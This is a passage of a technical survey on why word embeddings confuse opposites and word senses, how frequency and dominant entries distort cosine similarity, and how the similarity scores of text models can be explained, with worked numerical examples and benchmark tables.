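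The reasons found also depend on which model is used to describe them. *LADDER* (2024) uses language models to generate hypotheses about a classifier's biases, and different models emphasised different properties. They all found the known cue in a set of bird photographs, which was whether the background was land or water. Such agreement is reassuring for an obvious cue but may be rarer for a subtle one.

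### Shared blind spots

The describing model may also miss the same things as the network it describes. If CLIP gives the leaves of oaks and maples nearly the same embedding, neither Domino nor VisDiff can rank a phrase about the shape of the lobes highly, even if that shape is what the network misses. Dunlap and colleagues warn that VisDiff can inherit errors from CLIP, GPT-4 and BLIP-2. In the main test by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-32B both made and diagnosed the mistakes. The correct labels gave it some outside information, but when diagnosing a mistake it could still miss the same detail of the text that it had missed when making it.

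Studies of language models that grade other models' answers suggest that this risk exists. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

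A different kind of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised judging model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. However, grading an answer is a different task from explaining a classifier's errors, and none of these studies measured how often a model that does the explaining shares the classifier's blind spots.

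A person can provide a more independent check without reading everything. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied mistakes in recognising toxic comments. The method asks an annotator whether selected mistakes belong to the same slice, mainly choosing those it is least certain about. For several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with answers for only 2% to 10% of the examples. The annotator confirms that the mistakes belong together, but someone still has to test why the model makes them.

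## Why do word embeddings confuse different words, or different senses of one word?

Word2vec and GloVe learn word vectors from text alone. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so training gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours in the text. But words with different meanings can also share neighbours, which is why the vectors for "hot" and "cold" are similar. A word with several meanings can have different neighbours for each, but it gets only one vector, so the two senses of "bank" are merged.

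### Opposites appear in the same contexts

Suppose we count how often three words occur near three others in some invented text:

| Word | Near "water" | Near "weather" | Near "drink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| cold | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| scalding | 6 | 0 | 3 |

If we use each row as a vector, "hot" and "cold" have a cosine of 0.96, while "hot" and "scalding" have a cosine of 0.87. The opposite is closer than the near-synonym because people talk about hot and cold weather but not about scalding weather. More text would make these counts more accurate, but it would not move "hot" away from "cold".

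Learning from shared contexts causes other confusions too. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "British" include "American" and "Australian", which fit into many of the same sentences. Mrkšić and colleagues point out that this way of learning mixes up similarity with association, so a word can also end up close to words that people merely mention with it.

One test of how well embeddings capture similarity of meaning is SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs that people rated for that alone. The rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of GloVe's word vectors was 0.41, while the average correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings was 0.78.

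Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. It makes the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The method therefore pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is 1 minus their cosine, which pulls them together.
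- For each pair of words that started out close, with a cosine of at least 0.8, the penalty is any increase in their distance (1 minus the cosine). This preserves what the vectors learned from text.

The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tried it on GloVe and on Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases. They took antonyms from WordNet and synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases.

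| Lists used | GloVe | Paragram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Synonyms | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Antonyms | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The antonyms helped more than the synonyms, which supports the idea that much of the problem came from opposites having similar vectors. But the source of the list also mattered, since antonyms from PPDB raised GloVe's score only to 0.43.

Counter-fitting can also correct pairs that are on neither list, because moving one word affects its neighbours. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 pairs for which Paragram's similarity scores were badly wrong. The method fixed eight of them, including five that were on neither list.

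Counter-fitting had a smaller effect on a practical task. For a program that tracks what a customer wants from a restaurant, the researchers also treated competing choices such as "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms. The program scored 68.6 without word vectors, 72.5 with the original GloVe vectors and 73.4 after counter-fitting. Most of the improvement therefore came from the original vectors, even though they confuse opposites.

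Counter-fitting pushes a pair of antonyms apart regardless of where this places them relative to other words. A successor, Attract-Repel, introduced in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), takes those relations into account. Both methods still give each word only one vector. Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposites, so a word like "light" would have to move away from both "heavy" and "dark", whichever sense a sentence uses.

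### One vector for several senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what happens to the senses of a word that has only one vector. Suppose someone went through the whole training text and marked each "bank" as either bank₁ (money) or bank₂ (river), then trained a separate vector for each. The theorem states that the ordinary vector is approximately a weighted sum of these two:

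v_bank ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_bank₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_bank₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur.

The proof assumes a simple model of text in which each point has a topic, represented by a vector c, and a word w with vector v_w appears there with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w). Under this model, one can approximate a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and applying a fixed linear transformation to the average. If 80% of the occurrences of "bank" are about money, then 80% of the contexts in that average are too, so the money sense gets a weight of 0.8.

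Let the money sense have the vector (1, 0) and the river sense (0, 1), with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Then

v_bank = 0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

This vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the money sense and 0.24 with the river sense. A program that searches for words similar to "bank" would rank "loan" far above "shore", even if the user was reading about rivers. If the river sense made up only 5% of the occurrences, its cosine would drop to 0.05, and that sense would be hard to distinguish from an unrelated word.

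Arora and colleagues tested the theorem by creating words with two known senses. They replaced every occurrence of either of two unrelated words with the same made-up word, then trained a vector for it. With ten such pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted weighted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still 0.77. Unrelated vectors with 300 entries would have a cosine near zero, so the prediction is good but not exact.

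Real senses are harder to test because nobody has marked them throughout a large text. The researchers computed a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, then measured how close a weighted sum of a word's sense vectors could come to the word's own vector. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding. For a word with three senses, a random vector would reach about 0.1.

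### Recovering the senses

If a word's vector still contains its senses, it should be possible to recover them, but not from that vector alone, because (0.8, 0.2) is the sum of infinitely many pairs of vectors. Arora and colleagues instead split all the words' vectors at once, approximating each as a weighted sum of at most five directions from a shared dictionary of about 2,000, much as a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding. Since there are far fewer directions than words, many words have to share each direction, and the money sense of "bank" can be identified by the other words that share its direction.

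For "tie", the method found five directions. The nearest words to four of them were about clothes ("trousers", "blouse"), sports leagues, drawn matches ("goalless", "equaliser") and cables. The fifth, about opera singers, was a mistake. Such mistakes were common in the last one or two directions, because the method usually assigns five directions even to a word with fewer senses. It can also miss a rare sense, whose weight can be too small to tell from noise.

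To test the method, the researchers took 200 words with 704 senses and had students describe each sense with eight related words. The method was then given a word and 20 of these descriptions, about 3.5 of which belonged to the word on average, and picked four. On average, 65% of its picks were correct, and they included 75% of the word's true senses. Picking at random would give 17.5% and 20%. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well as the method.

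This test supplies the descriptions of the senses. When the method had to sort about 40 texts per word into groups by sense, its best score on one common measure was 11.5, where a perfect grouping scores 100. Three competing methods scored between 7.3 and 14.5. Newer models have not settled the matter, as the title of *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) indicates. (Word sense induction means finding a word's senses without a list.)

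### Frequent words look less similar than they are

Some apparent confusions come from cosine similarity rather than the words' meanings. In static embeddings, words that are about equally common tend to have higher cosine similarity than their meanings justify, according to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016).

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found a different effect of frequency in BERT in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They used more than 5,000 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context (WiC), a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water. The researchers computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors and counted a pair as "same meaning" if the cosine was above 0.8, a cutoff they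 had chosen to fit the training examples.

Treating pairs with a cosine above a cutoff as having the same meaning gave the right answer 66% of the time. For the most frequent tenth of the words, people had judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the cutoff. Among pairs that people had judged the same way, the cosine was also lower for more frequent words, even after the researchers accounted for the number of senses, the part of speech and the exact form of the word.

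A likely reason that a frequent word looks less similar to other words is that its vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, the researchers took ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. The radius of the sphere correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If the centre of a sphere is 4 away from the origin, the sphere covers an angle of 29° seen from the origin when its radius is 1, and 60° when its radius is 2. If another word's vector just touches the edge of the sphere, and only vectors within 15° of it count as similar, then about half of the sphere's angle qualifies at radius 1 and a quarter at radius 2. This argument applies only to two different words, so it doesn't explain why a frequent word also looks less similar to itself across sentences.

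A wide spread therefore does not prove that a word has several senses. Among the words in WiC, frequency alone accounted for 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone for 45%, and the two together for 58%. There is no simple correction. Adding frequency to a formula that predicts people's similarity ratings from the cosine raised the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts a vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that this solves the problem.

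### A few entries can dominate the cosine

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is a sum with one term for each entry of the vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each term contributes for random pairs of words. One to five of the 768 entries dominated the sum in the later layers of four contextual models, while no entry dominated in word2vec or GloVe.

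The most extreme case was XLNet, a language model from 2019. In its last layer, one entry averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77, giving them a combined length of only about 21. If the large entry were always 180, two vectors with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of about 180² / (180² + 21²), or 0.99. A few entries can thus produce the narrow cone that earlier studies found in such embeddings, while the rest of the space looks quite different.

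The dominant entries in a word's vector also affect which words appear similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single entry from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosine similarities between words accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, compared with 99.8% for word2vec. The dominant entries were strongly related to punctuation and to a word's position in the text, so a list of a word's nearest neighbours in BERT may reflect one entry that has little to do with meaning.

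To check whether the models depend on these entries, the researchers set one entry at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted words changed. The entries that dominated the cosine were not those that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. The remedy is to standardise each entry by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this, the cosines matched human judgements of similarity more closely.

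Rescaling can also change cosines without changing a model's outputs, as Steck and colleagues proved for certain linear models. Word2vec trains two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, and uses only the dot products between the two kinds. If we multiply the second entry of every word vector by 4 and divide the second entry of every neighbour vector by 4, these dot products stay the same. But "bank" changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8), and its cosine with the river sense rises from 0.24 to 0.71. Real word vectors are apparently not this arbitrary, since word2vec's cosines correlate with people's judgements.

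### Do contextual embeddings keep senses apart?

Contextual models don't have to merge the senses of "bank", but they may not place them in separate clusters. BERT's cosines reach only 66% accuracy on WiC, which suggests the senses are not well separated. That test is crude, though, because it uses a single cutoff for all words, and word frequency and a few large vector entries heavily distort the cosine.

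Word sense disambiguation gives a better idea of what the vectors contain. In this task, a system chooses a word's sense in a given sentence from a dictionary's list, usually WordNet's. A bi-encoder does this with embeddings alone. It computes one vector for the word in its sentence and one for each definition, then picks the definition whose vector has the highest dot product with the word's vector.

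Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that BEM, a bi-encoder from 2020, chose the right sense 77.2% of the time on a standard test of 4,917 items. Always choosing the sense that WordNet lists first, usually the most frequent, gives about 61%. Their own bi-encoder, built from newer parts and trained on better labels, reached 87.4%. Its accuracy dropped by about nine points when they replaced the word's vector with one for the whole sentence, so the word's own vector contains much of the information about its sense.

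The accuracy of these systems shows that one vector per occurrence can hold most of the distinctions in WordNet. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model forms one cluster per sense, because these systems were trained to tell senses apart. Philippov and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Loureiro and others, in which BERT came close to human accuracy on selected nouns with broad senses. That study used ideal training data, and Loureiro and others still did not consider the problem solved.

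### Rare senses and the pull of the common one

Systems that identify which sense of a word is meant tend to choose the most frequent sense too often. This is partly because their training data contains few examples of rare senses, as can happen with rare classes in image datasets. Philippov and colleagues found that the labels also contribute.

Most such systems learn from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people labelled 226,036 words with their senses. In SemCor, 73.7% of the labels are the first sense in WordNet. The researchers had GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, label all the words again. It disagreed with 21.3% of the original labels, and the share of first senses dropped to 68.1%. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else:

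| System | Accuracy with the original labels | Accuracy with GPT-5.5's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 82.3% | 87.6% |

Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on words whose correct sense was not the first one, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others. Because only the labels changed, this is good evidence that SemCor's labels had caused part of the bias. Imitation of GPT-5.5 probably doesn't explain the gains, because people made the test labels before GPT-5.5 existed, and a second set of labels from Google's Gemma 4 31B gave similar gains.

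### Language models on sense tests

Language models now do much better on these tests than the specialised systems of a few years ago. In a 2025 study by Meconi and others, cited by Philippov and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the right sense for 82.5% of 400 items, compared with 91.25% for a human expert. *Inspicio* (2026), which summarises such studies, notes that even the strongest systems made mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

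Philippov and colleagues tested 57 newer models, and most of the reported runs are from June and July 2026. The scores depend heavily on which labels are used. The table gives the accuracy of the same answers under the benchmark's original labels, a 2022 correction and the researchers' own correction.

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
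| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Always the first sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

Correcting the original labels removed about two thirds of GPT-5.5's apparent mistakes. However, the latest correction somewhat favours language models. Three lexicographers reviewed only 363 items, all of which GPT-5.5 had disputed, so they would have missed any wrong label that GPT-5.5 agreed with. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after these items were selected, gained nearly as much from the correction. This makes a bias towards GPT-5.5 in particular less likely, but language models may still share mistakes.

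The bias towards common senses must also be much weaker in these models. The first sense is correct for 61.6% of the items. Even if GPT-5.5 got all of those right, it would still need to get at least about 89% of the rest right to reach its score. When the researchers shuffled the list of senses, the accuracy of five models changed by only 0.2 points on average, so the models were not simply picking the first option.

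These scores would probably be lower if the questions didn't list the possible senses. Most of the test words are everyday English, so the test gives little evidence about unusual senses in specialised texts. The scores also come from the models' answers and don't measure their embeddings directly.

### Senses that experts don't keep apart

Many of the remaining mistakes involve distinctions that people don't agree on. The three lexicographers worked independently and all chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 disputed items. In one, they had to decide whether "evidence" in a report about a court ruling meant grounds for belief in general or evidence in the legal sense. When Philippov and colleagues merged such closely related senses, unanimous agreement rose to 63.1%, and the three best models scored almost 99% on the full test. Most of the researchers work at Glite, the company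 that makes the learner's dictionary from which the merged senses come. Three public lists of broader senses also raised agreement and accuracy, but by less.

Language models can also make the opposite mistake of separating uses that people consider the same. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, all older than those in the table above, on 20 words with clearly different senses, including "bank". When the models explained their reasoning first, they picked the right sense from a list 92.7% of the time on average. But when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, they were right only 84.9% of the time with the list and 78.5% without it.

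Most of the errors were pairs with the same meaning that the models called different. Half of the pairs had the same meaning, yet the models answered "different" for 61% to 69% of them, depending on the prompt. For example, one model separated "club" as a social or sports club from "club" as a body that makes decisions, but the pair was labelled as having the same meaning, an organised group.

Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 82.3% when the smallest Mistral model chose the word's sense in each sentence separately and a program compared the two choices. The largest Llama and DeepSeek models gained nothing from this method. The small model could therefore often identify the senses but failed to compare them.

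Zhou and colleagues also had people review 120 of the errors on these words. The reviewers judged that 54 were misunderstandings of the word and that the model's answer was right in 39. In a second sample of 140 errors, which involved WordNet's finer senses, they agreed with the model's answer in 76. They had read the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, an answer that differs from the label is weak evidence of confusion unless the test specifies how finely it divides the senses.

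## How can the similarity of two words or texts be explained?

A high cosine between two embeddings doesn't show what the words or texts have in common, and a few vector entries unrelated to meaning can produce it. One way to learn more is to compare a word with reference words that a person has chosen.

### Which colour is burgundy?

Word Confusion, the classifier-based measure of similarity that Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, also works for words that the classifier never saw in training. Suppose someone wants to know which basic colour "burgundy" resembles. They collect sentences that contain "red", "green" or "blue" and train a linear classifier to recognise the three words by their embeddings. They then give it the embedding of "burgundy" from the sentence "Burgundy is a deep reddish-brown shade inspired by wine". The similarity of burgundy to each colour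 is the probability of that label:

sim(w_i, w_j) = p(w_i | e_j)

where w_i is a reference word, such as "red", and e_j is the embedding of "burgundy".

The classifier turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the scores for "red", "green" and "blue" are 3, 1 and 0 (invented numbers), the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the reference words were instead "red", "brown" and "purple", with scores of 3, 3 and 2, the probability of "red" would be only 0.42 even though BERT's embedding of "burgundy" is the same, so the probability is hard to interpret without the list of reference words.

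The measure gives "cat" a higher score for similarity to "animal" than the reverse. People judge the pair the same way, but the measure's asymmetry may come partly from the reference words. An embedding of "animal" could resemble "cat", "dog" and "horse" about equally, so each would get only a share of the probability. Adding more species to the list would reduce the share of "cat" further.

The method needs a classifier that is usually right, because random guesses contain no information about similarity. The 90% accuracy on 1,000 words shows that BERT's embeddings meet this condition. The similarities come from the small probabilities that the classifier gives to the wrong words.

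Zhou and colleagues compared the measure with human ratings of word pairs. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the measure ranks the pairs in the same order as people do.

| Set of word pairs | Example of a highly rated pair | Word Confusion | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | berry, seed | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| WordSim353 | bank, money | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| SimLex | happy, glad | 0.44 | 0.39 |

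Word Confusion did better on all three, but the cosine was at a disadvantage. The classifier learns to give more weight to some entries of the embedding than to others, while the cosine used the embeddings unchanged. Standardising the entries first, which Timkey and van Schijndel had found to help, might have closed part of the gap. On SimLex, which tests similarity of meaning most directly, Word Confusion's 0.44 is only slightly better than the 0.41 of ordinary GloVe vectors and well below the 0.58 they reached after counter-fitting.

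The reference words can also stand for properties. To sort words by sentiment, the researchers used "positive" and "negative" as reference words and gave each new word the more probable label. They tried three versions of cosine similarity, averaging the embeddings of the reference words, the new word or both before comparing them. They measured performance with macro F1.

| Task | Word Confusion | Cosine, both averaged | Cosine, reference words averaged | Cosine, no averaging |
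|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Italian grammatical gender | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| French grammatical gender | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Fashion or gaming | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sea or land animal | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

At least one version of the cosine did better on three of the five tasks. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the difference between 0.86 and 0.80, the average over all three versions of the cosine. The lead over the best single version is 3 points, and most of that comes from Italian.

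Zhou and colleagues also used the method to test the idea that "révolution" first meant action by the people and later action by the state. They chose reference words for the people, such as "peuple", and for the state, such as "gouvernement", and trained classifiers on parliamentary speeches from different periods between 1789 and 1793. In 1789, "révolution" was mostly associated with the people. In 1792, the association with the state became prominent for "counter-revolution", and by 1793 it had also appeared for "révolution" itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fight against counter-revolutionaries caused the change in meaning, and they recommend checking this with other methods. The order of events fits their suggestion, but people and state were the only categories available to the classifier, even where a speaker meant neither. The choice of reference words may also have affected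 the result, although the other sets they tried made no drastic difference.

All these experiments used versions of BERT, so it is unclear how well the measure works with other models. The measure also doesn't identify the cause of a similarity. If the classifier gives "burgundy" a probability of 0.84 for red, the reason could be what BERT has learned about burgundy or the word "reddish" in the example sentence. Finding out which requires tracing the similarity back to the individual words of the text.

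### Dividing a similarity among pairs of words

Feature attribution divides a classifier's score among the parts of one input. A similarity score has two inputs, and whether a word in one text raises or lowers the score can depend on the words in the other. Methods for explaining similarity therefore divide the score among pairs of words, one from each text.

Take a very simple model that embeds a text by adding up the vectors of its words and uses the dot product as the similarity score. Let "hot" be (1, 2), "cold" (1, −2) and "coffee" (3, 0). Then "hot coffee" has the embedding (4, 2), "cold coffee" has (4, −2), and their score is 16 − 4 = 12. Multiplying out the sums gives one dot product for each pair of words:

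| | cold | coffee |
|---|---|---|
| **hot** | −3 | 3 |
| **coffee** | 3 | 9 |

The four numbers add up to 12. Most of the similarity comes from "coffee" appearing in both texts, while the opposites "hot" and "cold" lower the score. Dividing the score among single words would hide the effect of the opposites, because "hot" would get −3 + 3 = 0 and seem irrelevant. The table can also show where a confusion comes from. If the model gave "cold" the same vector as "hot", the number for that pair would be 5 instead of −3, and the score would rise to 20.

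In a real language model, the words in a text affect each other's vectors, so the score is no longer a simple sum over pairs. A second derivative can measure how much the effect of a small change to one word depends on a change to a word in the other text. The Hessian × Product method multiplies this derivative by the two inputs to get a contribution for each pair. In the simple model, it gives exactly the table above, but in deep networks such derivatives tend to be noisy.

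*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) instead uses a method called BiLRP. A dot product is a sum over the entries of the embeddings, so BiLRP works on one entry at a time. It divides the entry's value in each embedding among the words of that text, then multiplies the shares for every pair of words, one from each text. In the example, "hot" contributes 1 and "coffee" 3 to the first entry of one text, and "cold" contributes 1 and "coffee" 3 to the first entry of the other. The products are 1 for hot–cold, 3 for hot–coffee, 3 for coffee–cold and 9 for coffee–coffee. In the second entry, only "hot" (2) and "cold" (−2) have a share, which adds −4 to hot–cold. The totals are −3, 3, 3 and 9, as in the table.

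BiLRP finds these shares in a deep network by working backwards from the embedding. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Some operations in language models would change the sum of the shares, so the method treats certain quantities, such as the attention weights, as constants. BiLRP needs one backward pass for each entry of each text's embedding, so comparing two texts with 768-entry embeddings takes 1,536 passes.

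### Contributions that add up to the score

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, wanted the contributions to add up exactly to the similarity score. (A Siamese encoder embeds both texts with the same network.) They compare each text with an empty reference, r, made of padding. The method moves in small steps along a straight line from the reference to the text and averages the encoder's derivatives on the way. These averages, called integrated Jacobians, are J_a for text a and J_b for text b. The contribution of part i of text a together with part j of text b is

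A_ij = (a − r)_i · (J_aᵀ J_b)_ij · (b − r)_j

If every text has a similarity of zero to the reference, all these contributions add up to the score. Ordinary models don't meet this condition, so the researchers subtracted the reference's embedding from every embedding, replaced the cosine with a dot product and retrained the models. The best adjusted model had a correlation of 0.859 with human ratings of sentence similarity, slightly lower than the 0.876 of the best unadjusted model.

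In one example, this model gave two sentences about coffee a similarity of 0.82. The table of contributions connects "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". The contributions come from the model's ninth layer, where each word's vector already contains information from the rest of its sentence. Tracing the score back to the original words is more informative but can be much harder. At the ninth layer, 50 steps brought the sum of the contributions within about 0.005 of the score, while for the earliest layers the error had not started to shrink after 2,500 steps. Another model had an error of only about 0.01 at the level of the original words.

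A short list of the pairs that contribute most to a similarity score can be misleading. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many of them the remaining contributions changed the total a great deal. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all contributions to bring the standard deviation below 5%.

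The exact sum guarantees that nothing is missing from the total, but individual pairs can still have the wrong shares. If we swapped the −3 and the 9 in the table for the coffee example, the numbers would still add up to 12, but the explanation would be wrong. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* therefore makes too strong a claim when it treats the exact sum as proof that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached the score. The shares also depend on the reference, and padding is only one possible reference.

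A follow-up, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), introduces a version that keeps the model's original performance and an approximate version for unadjusted models. It reports that the models mostly ignore negation. Such a model might therefore rate "the coffee is good" and "the coffee is not good" as very similar.

### Testing the contributions

A better test uses a model for which the correct explanation is known. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which introduced BiLRP for images, trained a network to copy a simple hand-written similarity program and compared BiLRP's explanations with the program's rules. For text, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should contribute to the score. They measured the cosine similarity between each method's table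 and the correct one.

| Method | Average agreement with the correct table |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Dot products of the final word vectors | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

The dot products matched identical words of every kind, not just nouns. BiLRP was clearly better, but at 0.81 its individual explanations can still include wrong pairs. Some of the gap may also come from the model, which didn't count perfectly and may have used other words.

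For ordinary similarity models, nobody has a correct table of word-pair contributions to check an explanation against. Vasileiou and Eberle instead added up each word's contributions and ranked the words by their totals. They then put the words back into an otherwise empty sentence, from most to least important, and measured how quickly its embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order worked best across the models and data sets they tested. This is evidence that BiLRP finds the words that matter, but the test doesn't show whether it pairs them correctly, because the order depends only on each word's total.

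BiLRP can suggest why a model's similarity scores differ from human ratings. Scores computed from BERT's embeddings of the marker at the start of its input had a correlation of only 0.20 with human ratings of sentence similarity. BiLRP found that pairs of a noun and the marker that separates sentences were among the largest positive contributions to the scores. The separating marker has no meaning of its own, so these pairs may partly explain the low correlation. One could test this by leaving that marker out of the calculation.

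### Building the explanation into the model

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) surveys such attribution methods, along with models designed to make similarity easier to explain. In one design, each entry of the embedding is the answer to a question, such as whether the text is about sports. A language model answers the questions, and two texts are similar if they share many answers. A person can read the reason directly from the answers, but questions that work for all kinds of text are difficult to find.

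Another model, S3BERT, reserves parts of the embedding for aspects of meaning such as negation or number. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different numbers lowering it. S3BERT also learns to keep its overall scores close to those of an ordinary model, so its explanations have some connection to that model.

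Box embeddings represent each text or word as a box instead of a point, which lets similarity be asymmetric. If "cat" is a 2 × 2 box inside a 4 × 5 box for "animal", the overlap covers all of "cat" but only 4/20, or 20%, of "animal". Unlike the asymmetry in Word Confusion, this asymmetry doesn't depend on which other animals are on a list.

In all these designs, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the score, so it can't differ from what the model computes. Researchers still need to check whether each part means what its name suggests. For S3BERT, they could change only the number in a sentence and see whether only the similarity for number falls. An explanation of a redesigned model also may not apply to the ordinary model they wanted to understand.

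Set-based methods keep one vector per word and compare two sets of vectors. ColBERT, a search model, finds the best match in a document for each word of the query and adds up these similarities:

score = Σ over query words of (highest similarity to any word in the document)

The matches show exactly how the score was calculated. But a vector in the last layer may contain information from the whole sentence, so a match between "coffee" and "tea" could be due to the words around them. Deleting those words and recomputing the match would test this. Taking only the best matches can also hide conflicts. With the simple vectors from the coffee example, "hot" would match "coffee", and the −3 for "hot" and "cold" would not count toward the score.

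Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is guaranteed to be faithful, and they suggest treating each as a separate piece of evidence. For negation, for example, they cite both attribution results and a study in which most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. That study didn't use attribution, so errors in the attribution methods can't explain why its findings agree with the attribution results.

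### Do different senses activate different features?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an existing embedding as a sum of features, so an explanation can use features instead of words. *Xetrieval* (2026) explains why a search model matched a document to a query by listing the features that both activate. To check that the features preserve the information used in the search, it rebuilds the embeddings from them and tests whether the search still finds the right documents. It also gives a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asks it to identify the exception, which tests whether the feature has a recognisable theme. To show that a shared feature caused a particular match, one would have to remove that feature and see whether the document drops in the ranking.

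For a word with several senses, it also matters whether its features distinguish them. If "bank" activates the same features in a text about money and a text about rivers, a list of shared features won't show that the meanings differ. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, using 1,112 pairs of contexts from the Word-in-Context data. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both contexts, as "space" does in "an open space" and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half the meanings differ, as with outer space and the space between teeth.

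For each context, the researchers looked up which feature the word activated most strongly. An ideal autoencoder would have the same top feature whenever the meaning is the same and a different one whenever it isn't. They tested three publicly available autoencoders, each trained on a different language model:

| Language model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings | Accuracy |
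|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The top feature therefore contained some information about the word's meaning in GPT-2 and almost none in the other two models. Even in GPT-2, most pairs with different meanings had the same top feature.

In autoencoders trained on GPT-2's fourth layer, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 as the dictionary grew from 8 to 64 times the length of the model's vectors, then fell to 0.66 at 128 times. Newer types of autoencoder, designed to rebuild the vectors more accurately with fewer features, did worse on this test than the standard type.

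Minegishi and colleagues also report that contexts with different meanings are farther apart in the autoencoder's features than in GPT-2's own vectors. This would support their view that the features separate senses if contexts with the same meaning stayed close together, but this comparison included only contexts with different meanings, and random features would also place those far apart.

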